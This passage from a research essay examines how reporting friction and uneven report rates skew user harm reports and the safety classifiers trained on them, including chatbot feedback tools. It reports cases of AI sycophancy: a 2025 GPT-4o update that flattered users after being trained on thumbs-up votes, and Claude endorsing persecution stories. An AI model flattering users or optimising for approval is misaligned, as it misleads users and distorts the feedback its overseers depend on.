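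In a later case, Meta (2021) removed a Vietnamese network that had falsely reported activists and other critics of the government. Its members sent hundreds of complaints, and in some cases thousands, according to Radio Free Asia's *Facebook removes accounts targeting critics of Vietnam’s government*.

### Does friction screen out bad reports?

Cases like these are an argument for keeping some friction. If reporting takes effort, people who are merely annoyed may not bother, and reviewers can spend their time on real harm. *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024) notes that some platforms require users to explain their objection in a text box, which encourages them to think about why they are flagging a post and how it breaks the rules.

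The argument assumes that effort deters false reports more than valid ones. Suppose a platform receives 300 valid reports and 700 false ones, so 30 percent are valid. An extra step that stopped 20 percent of the valid reports and 60 percent of the false ones would leave 240 valid and 280 false, raising the valid share to 46 percent. But if the step stopped half of the valid reports and only 10 percent of the false ones, it would leave 150 valid and 630 false, and the valid share would fall to 19 percent. If a step keeps a share g of valid reports and a share b of false ones, it multiplies the ratio of valid to false reports by g/b, so it raises the valid share only if g is larger than b.

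That is plausible for careless reports. Someone irritated by a couple's holiday photo has little reason to write a paragraph about it. Such reports could make up much of the 34 percent that Etienne and Çelebi considered probably irrelevant. But a little effort doesn't stop them all. To report a post as false news on Instagram at the time, users had to choose "inappropriate" and then scroll to the last of eight categories. No one tested how many more irrelevant reports a shorter route would have brought in.

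Making reporting take more effort is a poor way to fix mistakes caused by confusion. A user who files a scam under "false news" is trying to report a real problem, and a longer form may drive them away without correcting the category. An extra screen could help if it explained how the categories differ.

The assumption is weakest for organised campaigns. The Pakistani network shared direct links, so its members didn't have to find Facebook's report button, and Auto Reporter automated the repetitive work. A compulsory text box would have slowed the campaign down, but organisers could have handed out text to paste. A woman with 200 threats in her inbox has no team or browser extension to help her, so the same extra step could be far harder for her than for the people trying to silence her.

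### How often reviewers uphold easy and difficult reports

The best available comparison comes from German complaints in early 2018, when Facebook's form for reporting illegal content was much harder to find than YouTube's or Twitter's. The Library of Congress's *Germany* (2019) gives the number of posts Facebook deleted, and the Berlin research institute HIIG calculated the removal rates.

| Platform | Form for illegal content | Items reported | Items removed | Share removed |
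|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | On a separate page | 1,704 | 362 | 21.2% |
| YouTube | Built into the reporting tool | 214,827 | 58,297 | 27.1% |
| Twitter | Built into the reporting tool | 264,818 | 28,645 | 10.8% |

Facebook removed a smaller share of reported items than Google+ but a larger share than YouTube, whereas its share should have been the highest if friction were a powerful filter. This is weak evidence against the filter, because the platforms had different users, content and rules. Google+ removed 46.1 percent of reported items, 19 percentage points more than YouTube, although Google owned both. Differences that large between platforms could easily hide the effect of a form.

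A filter can reduce the number of reports that lead to removals. Twitter had the lowest removal rate but took down 79 times as many reported items as Facebook. Much of this gap arose because Facebook users reported content through the ordinary tool instead. In July 2019, Germany's Federal Office of Justice called Facebook's form "too hidden" and fined the company €2 million for leaving those reports out of its figures. Facebook said it would appeal.

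Evidence from easy reporting systems is limited too. Participants in Ofcom's trial had no motive to file false reports. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015) examined Yahoo Answers, which did not penalise users for mistaken reports. The number of reports a person filed correlated with the number upheld, at 0.80 for questions and 0.92 for answers. The researchers concluded that a report was very likely to be valid, but the correlations would be just as high if moderators had rejected half of everyone's reports, so they don't show what share was upheld.

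A report's success also depends on its subject. One trusted flagger interviewed for *There is literally zero funding* (2026) described a very high success rate but explained that copyright and trademark cases are more clear-cut than political content. Another said that platforms had rejected reports of content that the flagger was certain was illegal, because it didn't break the platforms' own terms. Both were experienced reporters, so the difference in their results is weak evidence of how carefully they worked.

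Even a real rise in the share of upheld reports could hide a worse sample. Suppose the 300 valid reports in the earlier example consist of 200 about scams and 100 about threats. A longer form cuts these to 190 and 20, and cuts false reports from 700 to 200. Reviewers would uphold 51 percent of reports instead of 30 percent, and the platform could call the change a success. But reports about threats would have fallen from a third of valid reports to less than a tenth.

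## What changes when the harm comes from an AI system?

Most people who reported posts through REspect! were bystanders. A chatbot conversation normally has no bystanders, so only the user can report a harmful answer, as with a private message.

In some ways this user has an easier decision than someone threatened by an ex-partner, because reporting a chatbot doesn't risk revenge or the end of a friendship. But shame may matter just as much, since a report can send a very personal conversation to the company's staff. Someone who dislikes an answer can also ask for another one or close the window, which takes less effort than filling out any form.

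Bystanders can see a conversation with an AI system once the user shares it. According to OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?*, people can report a shared ChatGPT conversation without signing in. But people probably share funny or shocking conversations more readily than embarrassing ones, which would skew these reports too.

Some harmful outputs are what the user asked for. A man who uses an image generator to turn a photo of a colleague into a fake nude has no reason to report the result. His colleague may never see it, and if she finds it on a social network, she will probably report it there without knowing which AI product made it.

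*Ensuring Safety in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Aquino, 2026) explains that Google advises developers to learn from user feedback and users' failed prompts when they adjust their safeguards against such images. The failed prompts are probably more useful because nobody has to report them. Feedback could even mislead developers, since the user most likely to complain is one whose request the app refused.

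Unlike encrypted messaging services, chatbot companies can scan their users' conversations. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes automated checks on users' prompts, their uploads and ChatGPT's answers. A missing report therefore matters less if a classifier already recognises the harm. OpenAI's EU transparency report for 2024 gives harassment, self-harm, sexual content involving minors and violence as examples of what its moderation model looks for. A conversation that slowly persuades someone that they have overturned modern physics might contain none of these.

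### Harmful answers that users like

A user who is being flattered or misled may not see any harm to report. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for such cases in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. They used software that rates and summarises conversations while protecting users' privacy to find those that could distort the user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's moral judgments with the AI's, or lead the user to act against their own values.

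The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Among conversations that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues found that those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a thumbs-up more often than average.

In some conversations, Claude endorsed elaborate stories of persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED". In others, it wrote personal messages that users sent and later regretted, and some expressed their regret by saying "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up records what the user thought when they read the answer, but they may not regret acting on it until days later.

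Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because they couldn't see what happened to users afterwards. People who rate answers may also differ from those who don't. Even so, the result suggests that the report rate, e(x), could be close to zero for this kind of harm. If a developer used approved conversations as "not harmful" examples, the classifier would learn from wrong labels as well as missing ones. The study doesn't show that any developer does this.

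Some of these harms also don't come from any single answer. For *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) interviewed 20 long-term users of AI companions, recruited from Reddit. The harms they studied included unsolicited sexual content, which a user could report, as well as distress when a company changed or removed a companion, and growing emotional dependence. A user who has come to depend on a chatbot over six months has no single message to flag.

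Eom and colleagues found that users dealt with these problems mostly by regulating their own behaviour, and had no meaningful way to get help from the platforms. The researchers also argue that the stigma around loving a chatbot makes it harder to describe the resulting distress as a legitimate harm. People who take part in Reddit communities about AI companions and volunteer for interviews are probably more willing than most to discuss such distress.

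### The sycophancy episode of April 2025

Companies can use feedback to train the assistant itself or a safety classifier that checks the assistant's conversations. Skewed feedback changes how the assistant answers everyone in the first case, and which conversations the classifier detects in the second. The best-documented failure involves training the assistant.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day.

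OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how users' approval contributed to the sycophancy. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, the training system scores them, and the model becomes more likely to write responses like the high-scoring ones. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

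OpenAI's tests before release didn't catch the model's sycophancy, and none was designed specifically to measure it. The company gave the new model to a small group of users and compared the results with those for the old one, partly by counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their votes will also do well in a test that counts their votes. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users who tried it liked it.

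OpenAI didn't isolate the effect of the votes. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and the company said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. In a comment quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Ryan Lowe, who used to work at OpenAI, called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

This evidence shows that effortless feedback can produce a lot of data about the wrong thing, though it doesn't show that votes damaged a safety classifier. A vote takes one click and measures whether the user liked the answer. OpenAI noted that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so it can help a reviewer decide which answers to check, but a thumbs-up is poor evidence that an answer was safe.

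### Which button people choose

In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) studied how AI products collect complaints and where users expect to make them. They began by inspecting 40 products with generative AI features, most of them popular and all available free and in English. Eight had no way for users to give feedback on the AI. The other 32 included ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI, as well as AI features in shops, search engines and social networks.

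The researchers then asked 24 eBay employees, including designers, engineers and lawyers, to each judge the feedback tools of three products from a set of 12. The employees used 11 criteria, such as whether the button was easy to find and whether the wording was clear. Finally, the team built a prototype and watched 13 eBay users in the US try it during one-hour video calls. Each user imagined a problem with an AI feature, such as a biased, inaccurate or offensive response, and showed the researchers how they would report it to eBay.

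Participants readily chose the thumbs-down for an unhelpful or irrelevant answer. But when they considered the problem more serious, such as a potentially harmful answer, some skipped the thumbs buttons. They looked in menus for a report option or a link to customer support, and some wanted to tell the chatbot directly. Skipping the buttons was especially common among people who thought they were a simple vote and didn't realise that pressing one would open a form.

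The most visible button may therefore collect a larger share of the complaints about quality than of the complaints about danger. Frik and colleagues don't say how many participants chose each route, and with 13 people the counts would mean little. The participants also kept looking because a researcher had asked them to report something, and some of them might have given up at home.

A visible flag didn't solve the problem. When the researchers put one next to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, some participants couldn't tell how it differed from a thumbs-down. A visible flag tripled the share of people who reported in Ofcom's trial, but that result may not carry over to chatbots, because the flag in the chatbot prototype sat beside another button for complaints.

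#### Separate routes for legal reports

Some products had a separate route for legal problems. Their menus could contain both "Send Feedback" and "Report Violation", or just "Report", with no indication of what it covered. The legal routes usually took longer, with more steps, far too much text, and information about the company's other products.

Participants doubted that they or other users could recognise a legal, copyright or privacy violation. Frik and colleagues recommend a single option called "Potential legal, copyright, or privacy issue", so that users don't feel they need legal expertise. A company could then, if necessary, send users who choose it to a legal form.

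#### Categories for quality and danger

Every list of complaints included answer quality, but only some included harm, bias or offensive content, and these options were sometimes hidden in a second menu. Several labels were jargon, such as "overactive refusal", which means the AI was too cautious. Users may be complaining about this when they give a thumbs-down, so a company can't treat every thumbs-down as a sign of danger.

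The prototype's safety categories also confused participants. They mostly took "unsafe" to mean physical danger and didn't think of harassment or bullying. Those who chose "Stereotyping or bias" also chose "Offensive or inappropriate". Frik and colleagues suggest replacing three overlapping options with two, "Offensive or biased" and "Inappropriate or harmful". This should make the choice easier, but a reviewer would still have to separate bias from insults before a classifier could learn to tell them apart.

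They also recommend making the categories and comments optional, because a vote without details is better than no vote. That makes sense for measuring satisfaction, but a bare vote may be almost useless for finding harm. Suppose a chatbot gives 50,000 unhelpful answers and 100 harmful ones, and users press thumbs-down on 2 percent of the unhelpful answers and 10 percent of the harmful ones. The company gets 1,000 complaints about quality and ten about harm, so a reviewer has to read about 100 flagged conversations to find one harmful answer.

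Now suppose the form offers a safety category. Half of the people reporting harm choose it, and so do 1 percent of the people complaining about quality. The category then contains five harmful answers and ten unhelpful ones, so a third of its reports are about harm. But the other five harmful answers are among the ordinary complaints, where a reviewer is unlikely to find them.

eBay paid for the study, two of its four authors work there, and the company edited the manuscript to protect confidential information, although the researchers from outside eBay ran the user tests. The participants were aged 36 to 70 and imagined problems with shopping features. Someone who has just received instructions for self-harm may behave very differently. Frik and colleagues say user feedback may be more representative than trained annotators' judgments, but they didn't test this.

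### What current chatbots offer

OpenAI tells ChatGPT users to report a harmful answer by pressing the thumbs-down button, tapping "Select an issue", choosing "Safety or Legal concern" and following the prompts. Users who think the button is only for rating answers may never find this option. Shared conversations and GPTs (customised versions of ChatGPT) have their own report option, usually in a menu. OpenAI also has a general web form, and its *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* directs EU users to a form for illegal content.

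According to Mistral AI's *How can I report harmful or illegal content?*, the reporting form for its chatbot, Le Chat, requires the full web address of the conversation, and users who aren't sure of the category must pick the closest one. TikTok offers an "Other illegal content" option, so users don't have to guess.

These tools are built around harm that one user notices in one conversation. Frik and colleagues found that products rarely asked for feedback on a whole chat, although many asked for it on a single answer. *Constraining Participation* (2024) found that ChatGPT's interface encouraged quick votes and comments on performance but discouraged feedback from groups and discussion among users. If 50 people notice the same harmful pattern, the company receives at most 50 separate complaints, and no user can see that others have noticed it too.

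#### Google Play's rule

Android apps that generate content with AI must let users report offensive content without leaving the app. Google announced the requirement in October 2023, as 9to5Google's *Google Play requiring gen AI apps to let you easily report offensive* (2023) reported. The current policy, Google Play's *AI-Generated Content*, also says developers "should" use the reports to inform their filtering and moderation.

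The rule therefore requires the button but only recommends using the reports it collects. It doesn't set a maximum number of steps or list the categories a form must offer, so two apps could comply and still receive very different samples of harm. The word "offensive" also fits a racist joke better than a polite answer that encourages a delusion.

#### What happens to the reports

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) tested OpenAI's web form in September 2025. Its researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin, obtained harmful answers about self-harm and eating disorders, and reported the 20 worst. According to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, they received one reply in two weeks, and it didn't identify which report it was about.

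The test used a single account, and a missing reply doesn't prove that nobody read the report. But a user who gets no reply can't tell whether anyone read it, which could discourage further reports. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, updated in May 2026, says the company will tell people, "as appropriate", whether it took action on their report.

According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, its reviewers sometimes found that reported content broke a different rule from the one the user had selected, and acted under the correct rule. The published figures still count each report under the user's original category, so any comparison of harm types based on them reflects what users selected. OpenAI's own records could support better labels, but the company doesn't say in the letter whether it trains its classifiers on the corrected decisions.

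Published figures also don't give a report rate. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports about child exploitation for the first half of 2026, but these are reports OpenAI sent to the US clearinghouse for such cases, not complaints from users. Even a full count of complaints would leave out the harmful answers that nobody reported.

Outside researchers may soon be able to learn more. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which brings it under the strictest part of the Digital Services Act. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* explains that OpenAI must comply by January 2027 and give approved researchers access to data for studying systemic risks. It is not yet clear whether this data will include reports and the conversations behind them.

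### Harm reported outside the product

Some people affected by chatbots tell a support group instead of the company. One such group, the Human Line Project, collected accounts through its website between August 2025 and February 2026. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 185 accounts that remained after duplicates and answers with too little detail were removed. Users wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote 90.

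Pairs of raters with clinical experience read each account. They found descriptions consistent with delusions in 102 of them, and in 50 of those the chatbot had reportedly endorsed the beliefs. Four accounts from other people described a death by suicide. Morrin and colleagues stress that these unverified accounts can't show how common such harm is or whether chatbots caused it.

The two groups of writers described quite different things:

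| What the account described | Written by the user | Written by someone else |
|---|---|---|
| User had lost insight into their condition | 22% | 60% |
| User became isolated | 31% | 84% |
| A relationship broke down | 19% | 48% |
| Chatbot endorsed the user's beliefs | 38% | 26% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21% | 1% |
| User was under 18 | 13% | 1% |

Users were more likely than other people to describe what the chatbot had written. Other people mostly described what they could see from outside, such as isolation and broken relationships, possibly because most relatives never read the conversation. The people best placed to notice the harm may therefore be unable to identify the answers that contributed to it.

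The gap in insight matters most for reporting because, as Morrin and colleagues suggest, people in an acute delusional episode may not recognise or report what is happening to them. Relatives would then have to report the most serious cases without a thumbs-down button. But the cases relatives report may also have been more severe or more conspicuous to begin with.

Some of the differences come from the questionnaires. The form for relatives and friends had a direct question about whether the person had become isolated, which probably raised the figure for isolation. It had no question about previous diagnoses, so the two groups can't be compared on those.

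The way the group recruits also affects which cases it collects. More than two-thirds of the accounts came from North America. To appear in the data, someone had to blame a chatbot for the harm, find the Human Line Project and be willing to describe a painful experience to it. A person who still believed the chatbot had revealed a great truth would have no reason to fill in the form, so their case would appear only if somebody close to them reported it. Someone who was already isolated might have nobody to do that.

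These accounts couldn't easily become training labels either. The form for relatives and friends had no field for the conversation, so there was no text for a classifier to learn from. Brief descriptions are also hard to judge. The paired raters agreed in 71 percent of cases on whether delusions were present, only moderately better than chance, before a third rater settled their disagreements. A company could still use the accounts to decide what to search for in its own data, or to write descriptions for synthetic examples.

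Public databases of AI incidents select cases by press coverage. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) drew 9,705 entries from three such databases and represented each with one media article. A lawsuit over a teenager's death will get into the news, but a man who stops seeing his friends because he prefers his chatbot probably won't.

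## What does the skew do to a classifier trained on reports?

A company that trains a classifier on harm reports has some messages that users reported and many more that they didn't. An unreported message may be harmless, or it may have hurt someone who kept quiet about it. Researchers call this problem learning from positive and unlabelled data. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, compare it to using medical records, which list a patient's diagnosed diseases but usually not the diseases the patient doesn't have. If a record doesn't mention diabetes, the patient may not have it or may never have gone to a doctor.

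The simplest approach is to treat every unreported message as harmless, much as *TrollSpot* did with Disqus users. The classifier then learns to predict which messages people report. Whether its predictions are a good guide to harm depends on the report rate.

### How the report rate gets into the scores

Let x be the features the classifier takes as input for a message, such as the message's words and the age of the sender's account. Let y be 1 if the message is harmful and 0 otherwise, and let s be 1 if someone reported it and 0 otherwise. The report rate e(x) is P(s=1 | y=1, x), the probability that someone reports a harmful message with features x.

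People can report both harmful and harmless messages, so the overall probability of a report is

P(s=1 | x) = e(x) × P(y=1 | x) + P(s=1 | y=0, x) × P(y=0 | x)

The part after the plus sign covers false reports. If there are none, it is zero, which leaves

P(s=1 | x) = e(x) × P(y=1 | x)

The company wants to know the probability of harm, P(y=1 | x), but the classifier estimates that probability multiplied by the report rate.

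Under-reporting does little damage if the report rate is the same for every kind of harm. If users report 10 percent of every kind of harmful message, a message with an 80 percent chance of being harmful scores 0.08 and one with a 40 percent chance scores 0.04. Both scores are far too low, but they are in the right order, and a company that knows the report rate can divide by it to recover the true probabilities. Most methods for learning from positive and unlabelled data assume a constant rate, according to Bekker and Davis.

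If the reporting rate varies with the content, the classifier learns a mixture of how harmful a message is and how readily people report messages like it. An average score of 0.0005 could come from a harm that appears in 10 percent of messages and is reported 0.5 percent of the time, or from one that appears in 0.05 percent of messages and is always reported. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, point out that nobody can tell these cases apart from reports alone without further assumptions about who reports what.

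### Insults and grooming

Suppose a platform carries 10,000 messages that look like insults and 10,000 that look like early grooming, and 1,000 of each are harmful. The report rates below are invented, and the classifier treats every unreported message as harmless.

| | Insults | Grooming |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Report rate | 10% | 0.5% |
| Reports | 100 | 5 |
| Average score | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
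| Report rate with an easier button | 20% | 0.6% |
| Reports with an easier button | 200 | 6 |
| Average score with an easier button | 0.02 | 0.0006 |

The two harms are equally common, but the average insult scores 20 times as high as the average grooming message. Even a message that is certain to be grooming scores at most 0.005, the same as a message with a 5 percent chance of being a harmful insult. If the company sends everything above 0.005 to reviewers, the reviewers will see many doubtful insults and no grooming.

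The easier button nearly doubles the number of reports, from 105 to 206, which the company would probably count as a success. But it also widens the gap between the average scores from 20-fold to 33-fold. A case that is certainly grooming now scores the same as a message with a 3 percent chance of being a harmful insult.

The company gains one more example of grooming, so a classifier trained to detect only grooming would improve slightly. The wider gap between the two harms matters when they share a threshold or a limited pool of reviewers.

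A platform with 1,000 times as many messages would receive 5,000 reports of grooming under the original button, which may be plenty for a classifier to learn what reported grooming looks like. But the classifier would still score the average insult 20 times as high as the average grooming message.

### When reviewers supply the labels

A more careful company trains only on cases that reviewers have judged. It then has a selective labels problem, meaning it knows the right answer only for cases that an earlier decision picked out. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named the problem in 2017 in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Their example is bail, where a court only finds out whether a defendant would return for trial if a judge releases them.

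De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, explain that the model learns P(y=1 | x, D=1), the probability of harm among cases that people chose to examine, when the company needs P(y=1 | x), the probability across all cases. On a platform, D=1 would mean that a message reached a reviewer.

Those probabilities can be very different for insults and grooming. Suppose that users also report 0.1 percent of the harmless messages, which adds nine false reports of each type, and that reviewers make no mistakes. They uphold 100 of the 109 reports about insults, or 92 percent, but only five of the 14 about grooming, or 36 percent. A classifier trained on those decisions would learn that a message resembling grooming is much less likely to be harmful than one resembling an insult, even though the true figure is 10 percent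 for both.

Some harms may never be reported, perhaps because every victim is too young or too frightened to report them. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that a model can only extrapolate to groups it has no labels for, and that the extrapolation may be wrong.

Selective labels also make it hard to judge a replacement. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a company that made small loans and wanted to know whether software could choose borrowers better than its loan officers. When the software would have refused a loan that an officer had approved, the company could check whether the borrower had repaid. But it had no repayment records for loans that the software would have approved and an officer had refused.

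Messages that nobody reported create the same difficulty in evaluating a new safety classifier. Suppose it flags 1,000 messages. Users had reported 300 of them, and reviewers had upheld 240 of those reports. If none of the other 700 messages are harmful, 24 percent of the classifier's flags are correct, and if all of them are, 94 percent are correct. Unlike the lender, a platform can ask reviewers to look at the 700.

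### Why the usual tests miss the problem

Engineers normally test a classifier on labelled examples kept out of its training data. If those examples also came from reports, harms that people rarely report will be rare in the test too. A classifier that caught every insult and no grooming would find 100 of the 105 reported harms in the example above, or 95 percent, while missing half of the actual harm. With the easier button, its score would rise to 97 percent.

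Doctors call a version of this problem verification bias. They run the definitive test for a disease mainly on patients they already suspect of having it, and a diagnostic method that looks accurate on those patients may be less accurate on everyone else. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites work on verification bias from 1983 and more recent evidence that testing a model only on patients with known outcomes can badly misstate its performance.

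De-Arteaga and colleagues looked for the effect in data from a child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls to investigate. For 47,305 children, the researchers knew whether staff had investigated the first call, and if so, whether the child had been placed outside the home within two years.

The researchers first altered the data so that staff correctly rejected a large group of low-risk calls. A model trained only on the investigated calls then did badly on the rejected ones, but this showed only when the test included them. In the original data, they found no difference in overall performance, probably because there were few calls that staff would reliably have rejected.

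The closest evidence from content moderation is about hate speech. *NaijaHate* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro et al., 2024) had four Nigerian annotators label nearly 36,000 tweets, including a random sample of about 30,000. It scored classifiers by average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks hateful tweets near the top. The best scores were 83 to 90 percent on the usual kind of test set, which contains an unnaturally large share of hateful tweets, and 34 percent on the random sample. Perspective API, a widely used detector of toxic language, fell from 60 to 4 percent.

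Some of that fall is because hateful tweets are rare. Only 0.16 percent of the random tweets were hateful, compared with half of those in one of the other test sets. Suppose a classifier catches 80 percent of hateful tweets and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. If half the tweets are hateful, 99 percent of its flags are correct, but if 0.16 percent are hateful, only 11 percent of its flags are correct. The random sample also contained only about 48 hateful tweets, so the 34 percent figure is not very precise.

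The hateful tweets themselves also differed. Tonneau and colleagues had picked some of their training tweets by searching for keywords, and more than 92 percent of the hateful tweets in that group contained a keyword, compared with about 6 percent of those in the random sample. Classifiers trained on a more varied set of hateful tweets performed significantly better on the random sample. This is evidence that the way examples reach a training set affects what a moderation classifier can detect, although the selection here was by keyword, not by user report.

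On the social network Bluesky, the posts that moderators act on are also unrepresentative of the rest. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* found that 83.7 percent of moderated posts were unsafe, compared with 2.7 percent of randomly chosen ones. The researchers concluded that Bluesky's mix of human and automated moderation was missing some harmful posts. Testing a classifier only on moderated posts would not measure whether it can detect the harmful posts that moderation missed.

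### The proactive rate

Managers and the public can miss the same fault because the proactive rate rises when people file fewer reports. Suppose software finds 60 harmful items and users' reports lead to the removal of another 40, for a proactive rate of 60 percent. If a more difficult form cuts the 40 to 10, the rate rises to 86 percent (60 out of 70), while 30 harmful items that would have been removed stay up.

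An easier form has the opposite effect. If it raised the number of removals that began with a report from 40 to 80, the rate would fall to 43 percent. Meta's *Proactive rate*, a page explaining the metric, acknowledges that the rate may fall if user reporting improves. A manager judged by this rate would therefore have a reason to leave a bad form unfixed.

Some of the items that Meta counts as proactive finds also start with a user report. If someone reports a Facebook Page and the reviewer finds harmful posts on it, Meta counts those posts as proactive finds unless people had reported them individually.

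The rate also leaves out harmful content the company missed. If there were 1,000 harmful items in the example, the company with the 86 percent rate removed only 7 percent of them. PYMNTS's *Can AI Police Facebook?* summarises the *Wall Street Journal*'s reporting on the friction Facebook added in 2019. It reports that employees estimated the platform removed only a fraction of rule-breaking posts. Facebook (2021) responded that people were misunderstanding the proactive rate, which measures only the share of removed content that the company found itself. Facebook preferred to cite prevalence, which doesn't depend on how many people file reports.

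The proactive rate responds to real changes in detection. Social Media Today noted that Meta's proactive detection of bullying and harassment fell by 20 percent over three quarters of 2025, after the company decided to rely more on reports for less severe violations. But interpreting a change in the rate requires knowing how the number of reports changed.

### How the skew can feed itself

Once a company uses a classifier to choose what reviewers see, the classifier influences its own future training data.

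*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses a similar loop mathematically. It represents the crime records of two neighbourhoods as an urn, with a red ball for each crime recorded in one and a black ball for each crime recorded in the other. Each day the police draw a ball to decide where to send their only officer, then put it back. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour.

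If the neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the long-run division of patrols depends on chance and on the balls in the urn at the start. The police never discover that the rates are equal. If an officer has a 10 percent chance of finding a crime in one neighbourhood and an 11 percent chance in the other, the second eventually gets all the patrols, although a division in proportion to crime would give it 52 percent.

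Reports from residents weaken this loop, because people can report crimes in places the police aren't visiting. Ensign and colleagues give a formula for how patrols are then divided. If the reports reflect the true crime rates and carry as much weight as the officer's discoveries, the quieter neighbourhood gets 46 percent of the patrols, close to its fair share of 48 percent. If the same reports carry only 1 percent of the weight, it gets 9 percent. By this reasoning, harm reports are a valuable check on a classifier whose own outputs would otherwise determine all its training data, and friction weakens that check.

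But the check works only if the reports are a fair sample. If insults and grooming are equally common but insults get 20 times as many reports, the same formula sends 95 percent of reviews to insults. Any nonzero weight on the reports leads to this result. The loop no longer runs away completely, but it settles at the skew in the reports.

Real platforms are more complicated than an urn model. Meta, for example, ranks its review queue partly by severity, which should favour grooming, and partly by how likely reviewers are to confirm a violation, which would favour insults.

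### What happened in a simulation of Bogotá

The most detailed test of unequal report rates is also about crime. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) uses a survey in which Bogotá's chamber of commerce asks about 10,000 people whether they have been victims of a crime and whether they reported it to the police. In the first half of 2014, the share of victims who reported the crime ranged from 13 percent in the district of Usaquén to 33 percent in two other districts.

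The researchers simulated six years of crime that matched the survey, then removed crimes at random so that each district kept only the share its victims would have reported. They trained one model on all the crimes and another on the reported ones. Each day, both models picked the 50 kilometre-wide squares of the city where they predicted the most crime.

The model trained on all the crimes assigned about the right number of these hot spots to each district. The model trained on only the reported crimes gave Usaquén 20.4 percent of the hot spots it should have had, although it had the highest share of victims in the city. Kennedy, where 28 percent of victims reported, got 126.1 percent. A square in the low-reporting district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy for the model to mark it as a hot spot.

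Usaquén's report rate was a little over half the average for a district, but it lost four-fifths of its hot spots. Picking only the top 50 squares magnifies the difference, because a moderate drop in score can take a square out of the top 50. A moderation queue that sends only the highest-scoring messages to reviewers would probably magnify differences in reporting the same way.

Akpinar and colleagues simulated the crimes with almost the same kind of model they then trained, so the errors came from the missing reports rather than a poor choice of model. A much simpler model, based on a moving average, gave similar results. Dividing the predictions by each district's report rate brought the number of hot spots closer to the truth, but the hot spots were often in the wrong squares.

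By contrast, *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) used a single report probability for all of Baltimore, and lists this as a limitation. A constant rate leaves the ranking of neighbourhoods roughly unchanged, so the simulation couldn't have revealed the problem found in Bogotá.

Skewed reporting may distort a safety classifier less than it distorts crime maps. The Bogotá models used only the places and times of earlier crimes, so they had no other way to learn about crime in Usaquén. A classifier that reads messages can recognise an unreported threat if it resembles a reported one.

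### Tests on trained classifiers

Bekker, Robberechts and Davis tested uneven labelling on eight public datasets, including newsgroup posts, hospital records and descriptions of mushrooms. They hid the labels of all negative examples and many of the positive ones. Each positive example had a 20 to 80 percent chance of keeping its label, depending on attributes the researchers added.

They then compared several ways of training a classifier. Estimating the uneven labelling rates during training gave significantly better rankings than treating unlabelled examples as negative or assuming a constant rate. Ignoring the unevenness therefore reduced accuracy, even though the highest rate was only four times the lowest, compared with 20 times in the insults and grooming example. However, the researchers invented the labelling pattern rather than taking it from user reports.

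No published study appears to have changed a reporting flow, trained a classifier on the reports from each version and compared the results. Neither Ofcom's trial nor Levy and Robinson's work included training a classifier. The wider problem of selective labels has also received little attention in content moderation. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) gives a non-exhaustive list of 19 papers on it, only one of which is about social media moderation.

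Meta's two-click reporting tool in the EU could provide the missing data, but scams will be a hard case to study. According to GeekRadar's *The EU wants Meta to tackle scam ads before they reach* (2026), the European Commission issued preliminary findings on 3 December that criticise how Meta assesses and limits the risk of scam ads. If Meta improves its scam detection while changing the reporting tool, researchers will struggle to separate the two effects.

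### When the skew does little damage

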